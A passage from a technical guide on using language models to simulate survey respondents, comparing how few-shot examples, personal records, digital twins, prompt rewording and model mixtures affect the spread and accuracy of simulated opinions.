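5. Shuffle the newest layer among people in the same group, so that each respondent gets someone else's values, for example, and run the simulation again.

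A useful layer of persona detail brings the variance within groups closer to the human level without pushing the share of variance explained by group above the human level. If both rise too far, the layer is adding stereotypes. If only the average improves, as it might with a country label, the layer may still be worth keeping for estimating averages, but it doesn't fix flattening.

Shuffling the added values among respondents tests whether the new differences belong to the right people. The prompts stay equally varied, so the spread of simulated answers should stay about the same, but those answers should predict the real ones less well. If they predict equally well with someone else's values, the layer has added arbitrary differences. The test doesn't work for invented life stories, because they aren't true of any respondent to begin with. For those, the correlations between questions are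 the better check.

Some test questions should cover topics the persona doesn't directly address, because a persona that passes on one topic can still fail on another. For example, a sentence about caring for nature will dominate the model's answer to a question about climate change but may not affect its answer to one about trust in the courts.

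## Giving the model real survey answers as examples

When a persona lists only traits, the model has to guess how those traits shape opinions, and it often overestimates their influence. Real survey answers can replace some of this guesswork. A researcher can give the model few-shot examples, which show how a group answered similar questions, and have it estimate the group's answers to a new one. This makes group estimates more accurate but doesn't simulate individuals. A researcher can also show the model one person's earlier survey answers or interview and ask how that person would answer a new question. This is meant to restore the differences between individuals, but so far it has restored only a small part of them.

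### The data each procedure needs

Few-shot examples require only published tables of answer shares. For the renters and the question about apartment buildings, the steps would be:

1. Collect other questions that renters have answered, for instance on rent control or building heights, along with the share of renters who gave each answer.
2. Remove the target question and any near copy, such as the same question from an earlier year or with the wording reversed.
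3. Select the questions closest in meaning to the target. Judge this from the text alone, because choosing questions whose answers resemble the target's would leak the result.
4. Put about five of these questions and their answer shares in the prompt, name the group, and ask for the percentages on the target question.

The personal version requires records that link all of one person's answers. The researcher lists the person's earlier questions and answers (or pastes in an interview transcript), adds the new question, and asks the model how the person would answer it. Each real person becomes one simulated respondent. Linked records are often confidential. Garzón, Baron and colleagues (2026), in *From Demographics to Survey Anchors*, had to run a model on their own hardware because the terms of their survey data did not allow the use of cloud services.

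Keeping the target question out is harder with personal records, because a long record contains many related questions. Garzón and colleagues removed only the target question. They acknowledge that leaving related questions in may have improved their results, but deciding which ones were too close to the target would have required subjective judgments. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran a cleaner test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They already had people's records, and they invited those people to take part in entirely new studies. Leaving related questions in gives a realistic test if the planned survey covers topics already in the records. If the topic is new, it makes the method look better than it will be.

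### Showing how a group answered

In Meister and colleagues' comparison of answer formats, the few-shot prompts gave the group's real answer shares for the five most similar questions. When the models wrote lists of 30 answers, the examples significantly reduced the error for every model except GPT-3.5. They also helped the human workers who guessed the same distributions.

The published averages imply that the examples lowered GPT-4's total variation distance (TV) from about 0.25 to 0.21 when it wrote percentages, and from 0.29 to 0.26 when it wrote lists. This gain is useful but much smaller than the gain from asking for percentages instead of reading token probabilities.

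The examples also reduced exaggeration in the data on interest in books. When the prompt only named the group, on average 13 percent of simulated Democrats were "very unlikely" to read a given book, compared with 33 percent of real Democrats. With examples, the simulated answers came much closer to the real ones.

This may be an easy case, because every book question used the same four-point scale. Five examples are enough to show that many Democrats choose the lowest option for a typical book, and the model may have reproduced that pattern regardless of the book in question. A researcher can check for this by testing whether the average of the example distributions predicts the answers as well as the model does.

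The models in this comparison are now old. Newer ones may reproduce public opinion more accurately without examples, or they may benefit more from them, so the comparison is worth repeating with the model planned for the study.

### Showing what one person answered before

Garzón and colleagues simulated people over 50 in France, Germany and Spain with Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model. They tested two versions of each persona, one with seven demographic traits and one with about 175 of the person's own earlier answers on subjects such as health, work and money. Across 15 questions and 5,461 people, the version with earlier answers reduced the average TV from 0.422 to 0.280 and did better on 12 of the questions.

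The largest gains were on health questions. For self-rated health, TV fell from 0.51 to 0.13, but the records also contained answers to closely related questions, such as how often the person felt full of energy. On whether people had recently felt depressed, the longer persona did no better than the demographic one.

A better distribution doesn't necessarily mean better predictions of individuals. On a question about how likely people thought they were to be working full-time after 63, the correlation between simulated and real answers rose from 0.08 with demographics to 0.28 with earlier answers. A random forest, a statistical model trained on other people's answers to the same question, reached 0.44. Yet its TV was worse, at 0.60 compared with 0.33 for the simulation with earlier answers, probably because its predictions varied too little, as best guesses for individuals usually do.

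Garzón and colleagues also built personas from a 2004 US survey, using an average of 465 earlier answers per person, and had them complete a questionnaire on retirement saving. They measured variety with a diversity ratio, the number of distinct answer patterns divided by the number of simulated respondents. On questions about planning for the future, the ratio was 0.90 with earlier answers and 0.57 with seven demographic traits. On financial risk tolerance, it was almost the same (0.63 and 0.62). They couldn't compare these with a human ratio because the original respondents' individual answers weren't available. Random answers would also produce a high ratio, so these figures are weak evidence of realism.

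The original study of 270 American workers found that financial knowledge, thinking about the future and risk tolerance affected saving in combination. The table shows the standardized coefficients for the three combinations that were significant in at least one dataset.

| Combination | Real people | Seven traits | Earlier answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk tolerance × future | 0.13 | Not significant | −0.09 |
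| Knowledge × future | Not significant | Not significant | 0.09 |
| All three | −0.19 | Not significant | −0.09 |

Garzón and colleagues point out that only the personas with earlier answers produced significant combinations. Of the three combinations, one has the wrong sign, one doesn't exist among real people, and one is half the right size. A researcher relying on this simulation would have drawn the wrong conclusion about two of them.

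### Using interviews

An interview can include reasons and experiences that a questionnaire misses. In the best-known study, Joon Sung Park and colleagues studied 1,052 people (cited in Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026, *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*). Simulations based on interviews and surveys matched people's answers 86 percent as well as the people matched their own answers on a retest. With demographics alone, the figure was 74 percent. But Peng and colleagues note that the data aren't public, so outsiders can't check how much the interviews overlapped with the test questions.

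A much smaller study, *Leveraging Interview-Informed LLMs to Model Survey Responses* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2025), measured the spread of answers directly. It used interviews of about 15 to 25 minutes with 19 staff members of after-school programs. Playing each staff member in turn, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered a 15-item questionnaire about motivation to exercise. Adding the interview to the prompt increased the variance of the GPT and Claude answers, while Gemini's answers varied more when the prompt included demographics. In every condition, the simulated answers varied much less than the real ones.

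The simulated answers correlated with the real ones at 0.5 to 0.73, and the correlation was higher when the prompt included the interview. Prompts with no personal information still reached 0.5. Those prompts were the same for everyone, so the correlation must have come from differences between the questions. For example, most people agree that exercise has benefits and disagree that they exercise because others tell them to, and a model can predict this without knowing anything about the individual.

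### Digital twins in new studies

Peng and colleagues tested personal records on a larger scale. They built digital twins, simulated respondents that are each based on one real person's data. Each twin's prompt contained the person's answers to more than 500 questions on demographics, personality, thinking skills and economic preferences, about 128,000 characters of text. The researchers then ran 19 new studies with 1,784 of these people and had GPT-4.1 answer the same questions in the role of each person's twin.

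Accuracy was 1 minus the average distance between the twin's and the person's answers, as a fraction of the scale's length. A second measure was the correlation between the twins' and the people's answers, computed across people for each question, so differences between questions couldn't inflate it.

| Information in the prompt | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Over 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
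| 14 demographic traits | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The full record didn't change accuracy significantly compared with demographics, but it did improve the correlation, so the twins contained some extra information about who would answer higher or lower. The correlation without personal information isn't zero because people in some studies saw different versions of a question. A summary about a tenth as long as the full record worked about as well.

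The twins also remained too similar to one another. Their answers had a smaller standard deviation than the human answers on 154 of 164 outcomes. A full twin's answer was on average 13 percent of the scale away from the answer of a twin given only demographics, but 25 percent away from the real person's answer.

### Why accuracy hides lost differences

Accuracy can look respectable without individual differences because most of it may come from predicting the average answer to each question. *Item-Mean Surrogates* makes this explicit by dividing each answer into four parts. Here is an invented example with two people, Ana and Ben, who rate two proposals from 0 to 100:

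| Person and proposal | Average for the question | Person's general tendency | Person's view of this proposal | Noise | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, apartment buildings | 60 | +5 | +20 | +6 | 91 |
| Ana, bus line | 70 | +5 | −20 | −3 | 52 |
| Ben, apartment buildings | 60 | −5 | −20 | −6 | 29 |
| Ben, bus line | 70 | −5 | +20 | +3 | 88 |

Ana tends to give slightly higher ratings than Ben, but the larger difference is that she cares about apartments and he cares about the bus. The paper calls this specific preference the person-by-item signal. The noise in their answers would change if they answered again next month.

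Now compare three simulations of their answers:

| Simulation | Ana: apartments, bus | Ben: apartments, bus | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same average for everyone | 60, 70 | 60, 70 | 24.5 |
| Right differences, but everything 25 too low | 60, 30 | 10, 60 | 25 |
| Right set of answers, but people swapped | 35, 85 | 85, 55 | 44.5 |

The simulation that gives everyone the average has no individual differences, yet its error is slightly smaller than that of the simulation that captures those differences perfectly but rates everything too low. A researcher therefore can't tell from accuracy alone whether a simulation distinguishes between people. The last simulation has a nearly realistic spread but by far the largest error because it assigns the differences to the wrong people, as happened with the coin flips that each respondent kept.

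Real data show the same problem. On 133 of the questions from the digital-twin studies, predicting the average answer of the other participants gave an accuracy of 0.769, compared with 0.758 for the best version of the twins. In an earlier test of twins built from the same records, the twins reached 89 percent of the accuracy people achieved on a retest, while predicting the average reached 93 percent. This baseline needs human answers to the same question, but it shows that little of the twins' accuracy comes from knowing the person.

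### How much of the person the model recovers

*Item-Mean Surrogates* removes the contribution of the averages by subtracting each question's real average from both the real and the simulated answers, then squares the correlation between the remainders. In the digital-twin studies, the result rose from 0.1 percent with no personal information to 2.2 percent with demographics and 4.4 percent with the full record. The highest possible value is probably about 61 percent, the share of the variance that was stable in the retest data. The 4.4 percent is small, but chance doesn't explain it, because shuffling the predictions among the people in each study 10,000 times never gave more than 0.04 percent.

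The retest data also show that the twins recovered about a third of people's general tendencies but only a tenth of their specific preferences, which account for most of the stable variance. A person's own earlier answer to the same question recovered 58 percent of the specific preferences, so it is possible to predict far more of them than the twins did.

Part of the problem is that the model uses the records poorly. A regression using the same records, trained on other people's answers to the target question, scored 9.0 percent in the digital-twin studies. In the retest data, it scored 15.4 percent and the twins scored 5.3 percent. But even 15.4 percent is only a quarter of the ceiling, so much of the missing information may not be in the records.

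Whether the records help seems to depend on the topic. For ten questions about support for particular policies, the model recovered specific preferences that accounted for 13.4 percent of the variance between people. For 29 questions on other subjects, the figure was only 0.4 percent, although people's preferences were almost as stable on those questions. This may explain why earlier answers helped a lot in the retirement study, where related questions stayed in the prompt, but little in Peng and colleagues' new studies. A few answers close to the planned topic will probably help more than hundreds on other subjects.

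Restoring the spread of answers doesn't ensure that simulated people differ in the same ways as real ones. When Peng and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 further on the participants' earlier answers, the typical spread rose from 63 to 93 percent of the human level, but the specific preferences it recovered fell from 4.3 to 1.7 percent of the variance. Most of the added differences between simulated people didn't match differences between the real participants.

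### Comparisons between groups

Richer personal records might improve comparisons between groups even if they predict individuals poorly. Wang, Hunt and colleagues tested this by simulating how much Democrats and Republicans overestimate the other party's hostility. In a human survey, the four measures of overestimation ranged from 24 to 38 points on a 100-point scale. Six models simulated 1,387 partisans from the digital-twin data, given either each person's party alone, nine traits including party, or a written summary of the person's full record. The table gives the average error in points.

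| Model | Party only | Nine traits | Summary of full record |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 26.1 | 26.5 | 23.7 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 48.5 | 46.6 | 47.1 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 23.8 | 20.5 | 29.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 21.7 | 21.8 | 23.9 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 32.9 | 39.9 | 37.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.1 | 75.5 | 74.9 |

Only GPT-5.4 did best with the summary of the full record, and three models did best with the party alone. Most of the errors are also about as large as the human effects or larger. These errors may overstate the models' faults somewhat, because the human survey used a different sample of people and the simulated partisans had never answered these questions. The full answers might also have worked better than a summary. Still, a researcher can't assume that more personal information will improve a comparison between groups.

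## Varying the prompt and mixing models

Researchers can keep the prompt's description of a respondent the same and either reword the survey question from call to call or spread the calls over several models. Both methods widen the spread of answers and need no human data. But a person's opinion has little to do with how a researcher lays out the options or which company trained the model, so the added variation may not resemble real differences between people.

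### Rewording the question from call to call

Jang and colleagues call their version of prompt perturbation Prompt-Perturbed Argyle, after Lisa Argyle, whose team introduced silicon sampling. The persona's content stays the same, and for each call the researcher's software does the following:

1. Pick one of four option orders at random: ascending, descending, or one of two shuffled orders.
2. Pick one of three phrasings: a direct question, a question that names the scale ("on a scale of 1 to 5"), or a question in the third person.
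3. Pick one of three places for the persona: the system message, which holds standing instructions for the model, the user's message, or the user's message with a brief recap.
4. Send the prompt, match the reply to the option it stands for, and pool the answers as usual.

This gives 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 versions of each prompt. Each persona still gets one call per question, so the method needs no more calls than the standard procedure.

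On the 100 Pew questions, perturbation lowered GPT-4o's average total variation distance (TV) from 0.46 to 0.36. That is a real improvement, though asking for percentages did much better. It also helped when the personas' traits came from the people who had answered each question:

| Model | TV with matched personas | TV with perturbation added |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.482 | 0.394 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.543 | 0.346 |
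| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.426 | 0.285 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.491 | 0.315 |

Jang and colleagues then varied one feature at a time on 13 questions that they had set aside before seeing any results.

| What changed between calls | Average TV |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.481 |
| Option order | 0.416 |
| Phrasing | 0.422 |
| Order and phrasing | 0.375 |
| Order, phrasing and place of the persona | 0.374 |

Order and phrasing account for almost the whole gain, so a researcher can keep the persona in the same place in the prompt. In a separate batch, changing only whitespace, punctuation and a short prefix lowered TV from 0.489 to 0.475, about as much as two identical runs can differ. Evidently, the phrasing of the question or the order of the options has to change.

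Rewording open questions, which have no options to reorder, also increases variety. On five such questions, including ones about occupation and main news source, rewording raised the entropy of four models' answers by an average of 0.98 nats, compared with 0.01 for changes in spacing and punctuation. The gain was largest where the original answers varied least. For city of residence, the entropy of Qwen3-8B's answers rose from 0.38 to 2.37 nats. The answers were not compared with human ones, so these results don't show whether the added variety is realistic.

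### Real differences or position bias

Reordering the options can spread out a model's answers even when they don't depend on what the options say. If a model always picks the first of five options and the order is shuffled at random for each call, each answer's share approaches 20 percent, whatever the question. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, tested models on every option order, or a large sample of orders, and separated the choice of an answer from the choice of its letter. Jang and colleagues summarise the result as showing that reordering alone moves the answers toward a uniform distribution.

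Newer models still show position bias. Kreutner, Rupprecht and colleagues (2025), in *QSTN*, report that all nine models in their earlier tests favoured an option more when it came last. Llama-3.1-8B chose the same option over 20 times as often when it came last as when it came first. Only 8 percent of its answers stayed the same when the options were reversed, compared with 50 percent for Llama-3.3-70B and 69 percent for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Llama-3.1-8B also gained a great deal from perturbation, and position bias probably accounts for some of that gain.

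Because almost any added spread lowers the TV of a collapsed simulation, Jang and colleagues offer three tests to show that theirs has structure.

One test counts the questions on which Democratic and Republican personas differ significantly. Perturbation raised the count from 27 to 33 of 50, while the number on which everyone gave the same answer fell from 6 to 2. Noise unrelated to the persona would usually blur party differences, so the increase is good evidence that perturbation does more than add noise. But the test doesn't show whether the new differences match real ones in size or direction.

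Another test compares the simulated party gap on each question with the gap in the Pew data. The correlation rose from 0.573 to 0.678, and the share of questions where the simulated gap pointed the right way rose from 64 to 76 percent. But the test used only 25 questions, so the second increase amounts to three questions, and the 95 percent interval around a correlation of 0.573 runs from about 0.23 to 0.79. The test also can't rule out stereotyping, because a correlation can rise even if the simulation exaggerates every gap.

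The remaining test compares the pooled answers with the distribution the same model describes when asked for percentages. For Qwen3-8B, perturbation reduced the TV between the two from 0.507 to 0.291, and the perturbed answers were closer to the description than to uniform (0.360). Qwen2.5-7B showed the same pattern. Jang and colleagues conclude that perturbation moves answers toward what the model has learned about the public, but random noise can produce the same pattern. Suppose a model describes the renters' answers as 8, 14, 22, 34 and 22 percent, but every call returns 4. The TV between the two is 0.66. Replacing a random half of the answers with uniform guesses gives 10, 10, 10, 60 and 10 percent. That distribution has a TV of 0.28 from the description and 0.40 from uniform, although the added answers contain no information.

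A better control would add uniform guesses to the unperturbed answers until they have the same entropy as the perturbed ones. If the perturbed answers still have a lower TV and more accurate party gaps, perturbation adds more than uniform noise.

The gains Jang and colleagues found suggest that the added variation is more than uniform noise. Gains were larger on questions where most people agree, whereas uniform noise should help most on questions that divide the public evenly, because the right answer there is closest to uniform. On questions about values, total variation distance (TV) fell by 0.093 where real answers had low entropy and by 0.056 where they had high entropy. On factual questions, it fell by 0.155 and 0.104, respectively. On one value question, TV fell from 0.874 to 0.255. Most people agree on that question, so flattening the answers could not alone have reduced TV that much.

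Other results look more like drift toward uniform. On eight Pew questions with two options, perturbation raised Qwen2.5-7B's TV from 0.150 to 0.222. If a model favours one position, swapping the two options makes its overall answers more evenly split, which increases the error when the public isn't evenly split. There is no uniform-guessing baseline for the 100 questions. Uniform guessing scored 0.381 on the Pew questions that Meister and colleagues used, so GPT-4o's 0.36 may be only slightly better than having no information.

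### How arbitrary changes can reveal group differences

The two findings are easier to reconcile if the option order shifts the model's scores. Suppose a model's score for "support" exceeds its score for "oppose" by 10 nats for every renter and by 4 for every homeowner. At temperature 1, nearly 100 percent of renters and 98 percent of homeowners support the proposal, so the two groups look almost the same. Now suppose that one option order adds 6 nats to both leads and the other subtracts 6. Averaged over the two orders, 99 percent of renters still support the proposal, but only 56 percent of homeowners do.

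Varying the order revealed a difference between groups that the model already represented, but within each group it created only noise. Whether a particular homeowner supports the proposal depends on which order that call happened to use. The variation can therefore follow party lines, as Jang and colleagues found, without distinguishing individual Democrats. How much the order shifts the answers also depends on the model, so there is no reason to expect 56 percent to match the real share.

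*Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) found that reversing the answer scale moved average answers by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. The paper therefore reverses the scale for half the answers, so that the bias partly cancels in the average. But on a five-point scale this shift is 0.8 points, so mixing the two orders equally adds 0.16 to the variance. In the example town, where the real variance among renters is 1.55, about a tenth of the variance would then come from the layout of the question.

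*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023) found that shuffling the answer options made every model's answers slightly less representative of the public, perhaps partly because the human respondents had seen the options in their natural order. A list that runs from "agree" to "strongly disagree" to "neither" is also confusing. Reversing the scale and rewording the question is safer than shuffling ordered answers, although Jang and colleagues didn't test that combination on its own.

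The benefit may also shrink as models become less sensitive to layout. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026), the answers of 640 personas run on GPT-6-sol differed from the real population's by an average of 31 percentage points across seven questions. Shuffling the answer options raised the gap to 33 points. Such a small change doesn't support shuffling as a remedy for that model, but the study used temperature 0, and its gap measures error in the answer shares without isolating how varied the answers were.

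### What a mixture of models adds

A researcher can mix models by sending some of the calls to each. The mixture's variance follows the law of total variance:

Var(mixture) = Σₘ wₘ σₘ² + Σₘ wₘ (μₘ − μ)²

where wₘ is the share of answers from model m, μₘ and σₘ are the average and standard deviation of its answers, and μ is the average of the whole mixture. The first sum is the average spread inside the models. The second is the spread between their averages.

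Suppose two models simulate the same group on a five-point scale. One has an average of 4.0 and the other 3.0, and both have a standard deviation of 0.3. In equal parts, they give

Var = 0.3² + 0.5² = 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.34

The standard deviation is therefore 0.58, almost twice that of either model. The increase comes entirely from the difference between the two models' averages. If both had averaged 4.0, the mixture's standard deviation would have been 0.3, however many answers the researcher collected.

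For the mixture to reach the real renters' standard deviation of about 1.24, these two models' average answers for the same people would have to differ by 2.4 points. At least one of those averages would then be badly wrong. Even with the right standard deviation, the mixture's answers would form two narrow clusters with little between them.

Models disagree because of their training data, their tuning and their habits with rating scales. People disagree because of their circumstances, interests and values. These could produce similar patterns, since one model may have learned more from one kind of text than another, but a researcher has to test this. Two checks are possible with human data:

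- Compare questions. If the models' disagreement resembles people's, the models should differ most on questions that divide people in the same group.
- Compare pairs of questions. If renters who favour apartments also tend to favour a new bus line, the models that rate apartments higher should rate the bus line higher too.

Neither check is very informative with two or three models, because a correlation over three points is nearly meaningless. The number of models also limits how many patterns of disagreement the mixture can produce. If each of six models always gives the same answers for a given persona, the mixture can simulate at most six different people with that persona.

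Averaging may still reduce errors in the estimated shares. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, six models had average gaps of 23 to 31 points from the population. An equal mixture of all six can't have an average gap above their mean of 27.5 points. Its gap is smaller than the best model's only if enough of the models' errors are in opposite directions.

Abels and colleagues also report an ensemble average across their 12 models, but they score it by the error in average answers, which doesn't measure spread. Each model alone produced too little variance, so a mixture could match human variance only if the models' averages differed, in which case some of those averages would be wrong.

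### How alike different models are

*Can LLMs Simulate Human Behavioral Variability?* (Qiu, Brisebois and Sun, 2025) reports the most direct test of a mixture. In the task, 106 people had one minute to name words beginning with F. Each model received a person's age, education and number of correct words, and produced a list in that person's place. For the mixtures, the researchers kept 33 configurations (models with particular reasoning settings) that produced about the right number of words. They picked one configuration's list at random for each person, and repeated this 1,000 times.

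| Source of the 106 lists | Different words |
|---|---|
| People | 476 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the most varied single model | 226 |
| Mixtures, average | 179 |
| Mixtures, range | 143–214 |

None of the 1,000 mixtures matched the best single model, and none had even half as many different words as the people did. But the mixtures were more varied than a typical model: the 21 configurations that Qiu and colleagues analysed individually averaged about 117 different words. Mixing may therefore help a researcher who doesn't know which model is most varied, but one who knows would have done better with that model alone.

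The mixtures fell short because the models used largely the same words. In an average pair of models, 74 percent of the words in the smaller vocabulary also appeared in the larger one. Among Anthropic's models the figure was 90 percent, so mixing several versions from one company adds little variety. Newer versions weren't more varied. Claude 4.5 Sonnet produced 110 different words, less than half as many as Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

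This task measures vocabulary, and its results may not carry over to rating scales, where two models can use the same five options in very different proportions. In both cases, researchers need to measure how much models differ before relying on a mixture.

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, found similar overlap in longer replies. They tested more than 70 models on 100 open requests, such as writing a metaphor about time or a motto for a social media page. They represented each reply's meaning as a list of numbers and used these lists to score similarity, with 1 for identical meanings. The average similarity between replies from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the same developer wrote the same motto word for word. Jiang and colleagues warn that combining models may not produce true diversity when their training overlaps.

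Those scores are hard to interpret without knowing how similar replies with different ideas tend to be. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) measured the similarity between replies that answered the same request with different ideas. The median was 0.70 to 0.72, because replies to one request share a topic and a format. Between 20 and 32 percent of these pairs exceeded 0.8, the level that the original study treated as convergence. A similarity of 0.71 between two models' replies is therefore no evidence that they express the same idea.

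Some of the effect remains even if this criticism is right. In the original study, pairs of responses to the same request had similarity scores above 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues also avoided similarity scores by sorting 750 metaphors about time from 15 newer models by what they compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5 percent of them. Neither study collected human replies, and people might often choose rivers too, so the results show that models overlap heavily but not how much more they overlap than people do.

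Schaeffer and colleagues also found that changing the prompt reliably made the replies more varied. Rare metaphors already appeared under the ordinary prompt, which suggests that different prompts can bring out variety that a model seldom produces. The remaining difficulty in simulating a population is to bring out each view in proportion to the number of people who hold it.

### Assigning a version once or redrawing it

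A researcher who varies prompts or models must also decide how long each simulated respondent keeps the same one. Suppose the two models from the earlier example simulate many respondents who share one persona. The models' standard deviation of 0.3 comes from variation between repeated calls.

| Assignment | Variance between respondents | Variance within respondents | Standard deviation of all answers | Reliability |
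|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model for everyone | 0 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0 |
| A model drawn once for each respondent | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| A model redrawn for every call | 0 | 0.34 | 0.58 | 0 |

The last two rows look the same in a single round of answers and differ only if the researcher asks again. If each respondent keeps the same model, those who answered about 4 will do so again, but if every call draws a new model, half of them will move by about a point.

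Drawing a prompt or model once per respondent gives stable but arbitrary differences between respondents. The reliability of 0.74 is close to human values, even though nothing about a respondent explains why they got one model and not the other. Redrawing for every call gives only within-person noise. Prompt-Perturbed Argyle redraws, and it nearly quadrupled the entropy of a single persona's repeated answers.

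Some noise is realistic. *Answering the persona, not the person* points out that survey researchers have long treated answers as partly random. In Zaller and Feldman's well-known account, people average whatever considerations come to mind at that moment, so the same person may answer differently another day. Redrawing the prompt's wording can imitate this if retest data show how much people's answers vary, but it can't replace the stable differences between people that make up most of the human variance.

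A researcher can easily keep the same version for each simulated individual. *Parametric Social Identity Injection and Diversification in Public Opinion Simulation* (2026) includes a comparison method that draws one of five prompt languages for each individual, with a fixed random seed so that a rerun produces the same assignment. A researcher can store an option order, wording or model with each persona in the same way.

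The researcher can also assign each respondent a model for one question or for the whole survey. If a respondent keeps the same model throughout, that model's leanings influence all of their answers. When one model is more favourable to both apartments and bus lines, simulated renters who support apartments will tend to support bus lines too, whether or not real renters do. If the researcher draws a model separately for each question and reuses it only when that question is repeated, the answers are stable, but the differences added by mixing models are unrelated across questions. A study that reports only "random assignment" omits this choice, which can change its correlations.

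Keeping one model or option order throughout may also mostly create respondents who generally answer high or low. In the human retest data, such tendencies made up only a small part of the real variance.

### Learning the mixture from human data

A mixture can combine several prompts on one model, and human data can help choose the prompts. *Prompts to Proxies* (2025) tested a single prompt by asking Gemini 2.0 Flash to answer each Pew question 300 times as an average American adult. The answers barely varied, with an average entropy of 0.016, and their error was higher than that of any of the paper's three ensembles. But if an ensemble's weights are equal or hand-picked, the weight of each part may not match the population share of the people it represents.

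Bui, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture-of-Personas Language Models for Population Simulation*, learn those weights from human writing. Each part of their mixture combines a persona with a real example:

p(y | x) = Σₖ πₖ Σⱼ Ωₖⱼ p(y | persona k, example j, x)

Here x is the request, such as the title of a film to review, and y is the reply. The weight πₖ is the chance of drawing persona k, and Ωₖⱼ is the chance of drawing example j once the persona is known. The procedure has four steps:

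1. Collect human replies and the requests they answered. The records can be anonymous.
2. Write the personas, or sort similar records into clusters and have a language model summarise each cluster as a persona.
3. Train a small network to set the weights so that the mixture gives the real replies as much probability as possible. The language model itself stays unchanged. During training, hide each reply from the examples used to predict it, or the network would learn to copy.
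4. For each new reply, draw a persona and an example according to the weights, put both in the prompt, and sample at a temperature learned for that persona.

Step 3 requires the probabilities of whole replies, so in practice it needs an open-weight model. Bui and colleagues trained the weights on Llama3-8B, then applied them to Gemma and Mistral models without retraining.

They tested the method on news articles and on restaurant and film reviews. Their main measure was the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which represents texts as points and is lower when the generated points are distributed more like the real ones. On reviews from the film site IMDB, the mixture scored 0.77 and the best alternative 2.48. The improvement averaged 58 percent across the four datasets. A classifier trained on the generated IMDB reviews was almost as accurate as one trained on real reviews, scoring 0.865 compared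 with 0.877, where 1 is perfect.

This is more principled than mixing arbitrary wordings or models, because it gives more weight to personas that make the human replies more likely. But Bui and colleagues didn't test the method on survey answers, and good results on film reviews don't establish that it would reproduce opinions on taxes or housing.

The persona weights depend on the request. This suits film reviews, because an art-house film and an action film attract different reviewers, but in a survey the same people answer every question, so the share of each persona should stay fixed. The published method also draws a new persona and example for every reply. To simulate a panel, a researcher would have to learn one set of weights for all questions, draw a persona and example once for each respondent, and use them for all of that respondent's answers. Even then, the method would have no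 information about which views go together in one person, because the examples come from anonymous records.

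## Comparing the fixes when simulated people must answer consistently

Most studies test these remedies on one question at a time. But a real person's opinions on different questions are related, and most of them are the same a week later. Bang and colleagues test the common remedies for both patterns and find that much of the remedies' apparent success comes from random answers. They also propose a persona that gives each simulated respondent lasting opinions of their own, which does better but still falls well short of human data.

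### Opinions that are too closely connected

Bang and colleagues simulated respondents to three US surveys:

- In an op-ed study, 622 people answered 14 questions on climate, financial regulation, infrastructure, veterans' care and taxes. Most answered them again ten days later.
- In the 2024 General Social Survey (GSS), 856 people answered 12 questions on topics such as redistribution, crime and abortion. An older panel, with two years between rounds, shows how stable such answers are.
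- In a spending study, 1,284 people rated federal spending in five areas.

Each persona listed a respondent's age, gender, race, education, party and ideology. For two open-weight models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-26B, the researchers read the probabilities the model assigned to the answers. They used GPT-6.1 Sol, a closed model, only for the op-ed study, where it answered all of a persona's questions in one reply. The table compares the simulations with real respondents, whose value is always 1.

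| Model and survey | Correlation between unrelated topics | Gap between parties | Standard deviation within parties | Variance explained by party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, op-ed study | 1.73 | 1.84 | 0.91 | 3.18 |
| Qwen, GSS | 2.36 | 1.39 | 0.83 | 2.46 |
| Qwen, spending study | 1.58 | 1.55 | 0.87 | 2.74 |
| Gemma, op-ed study | 2.80 | 1.76 | 0.56 | 4.30 |
| Gemma, GSS | 3.23 | 1.56 | 0.63 | 3.21 |
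| Gemma, spending study | 2.04 | 1.76 | 0.62 | 3.70 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, op-ed study | 4.65 | 2.23 | 0.41 | 7.56 |

Among real people, opinions on climate policy are only weakly correlated with opinions on veterans' care. In the simulations, opinions on unrelated issues like these were 1.6 to 4.6 times as correlated as among real people, and party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variance. The correlations differed by at most 8 percent between two samples of real people.

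GPT-6.1 Sol did worst on every measure, but unlike the other models, it gave all its answers in one reply, so earlier answers may have influenced later ones. The comparison therefore doesn't show that larger models are worse.

The political scientist Philip Converse argued in 1964 that most citizens form opinions issue by issue, and that only those who follow politics closely hold a consistent set. The simulated populations resemble a country where everyone follows politics closely and holds consistent opinions.

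Barrie and Cerina (2026), in *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, found the same fault in a wider comparison of 28 models with the GSS on 52 attitude questions. By one measure, a single dimension, such as left to right, accounted for a substantially larger share of the variance in the simulations than among real people. The weaker dimensions, which distinguish people who agree on the main one, were partly missing. Controlling for the persona's traits reduced the connection between answers far more in the simulations than among people, so much of the excess seems to come from the traits in the prompt.

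The fault also appears outside politics. *Plausible but Not Valid* uses a survey of 263 Lithuanian employees about their work, with groups of questions that measure separate things, such as doing one's own tasks well and helping colleagues. In the employees' answers, a third of the pairs of groups were too closely related to pass a standard test of whether they measure different things, compared with two thirds in the simulated answers. Neither an instruction to avoid bias nor complete sets of real answers in the prompt eliminated the difference between simulated and human data.

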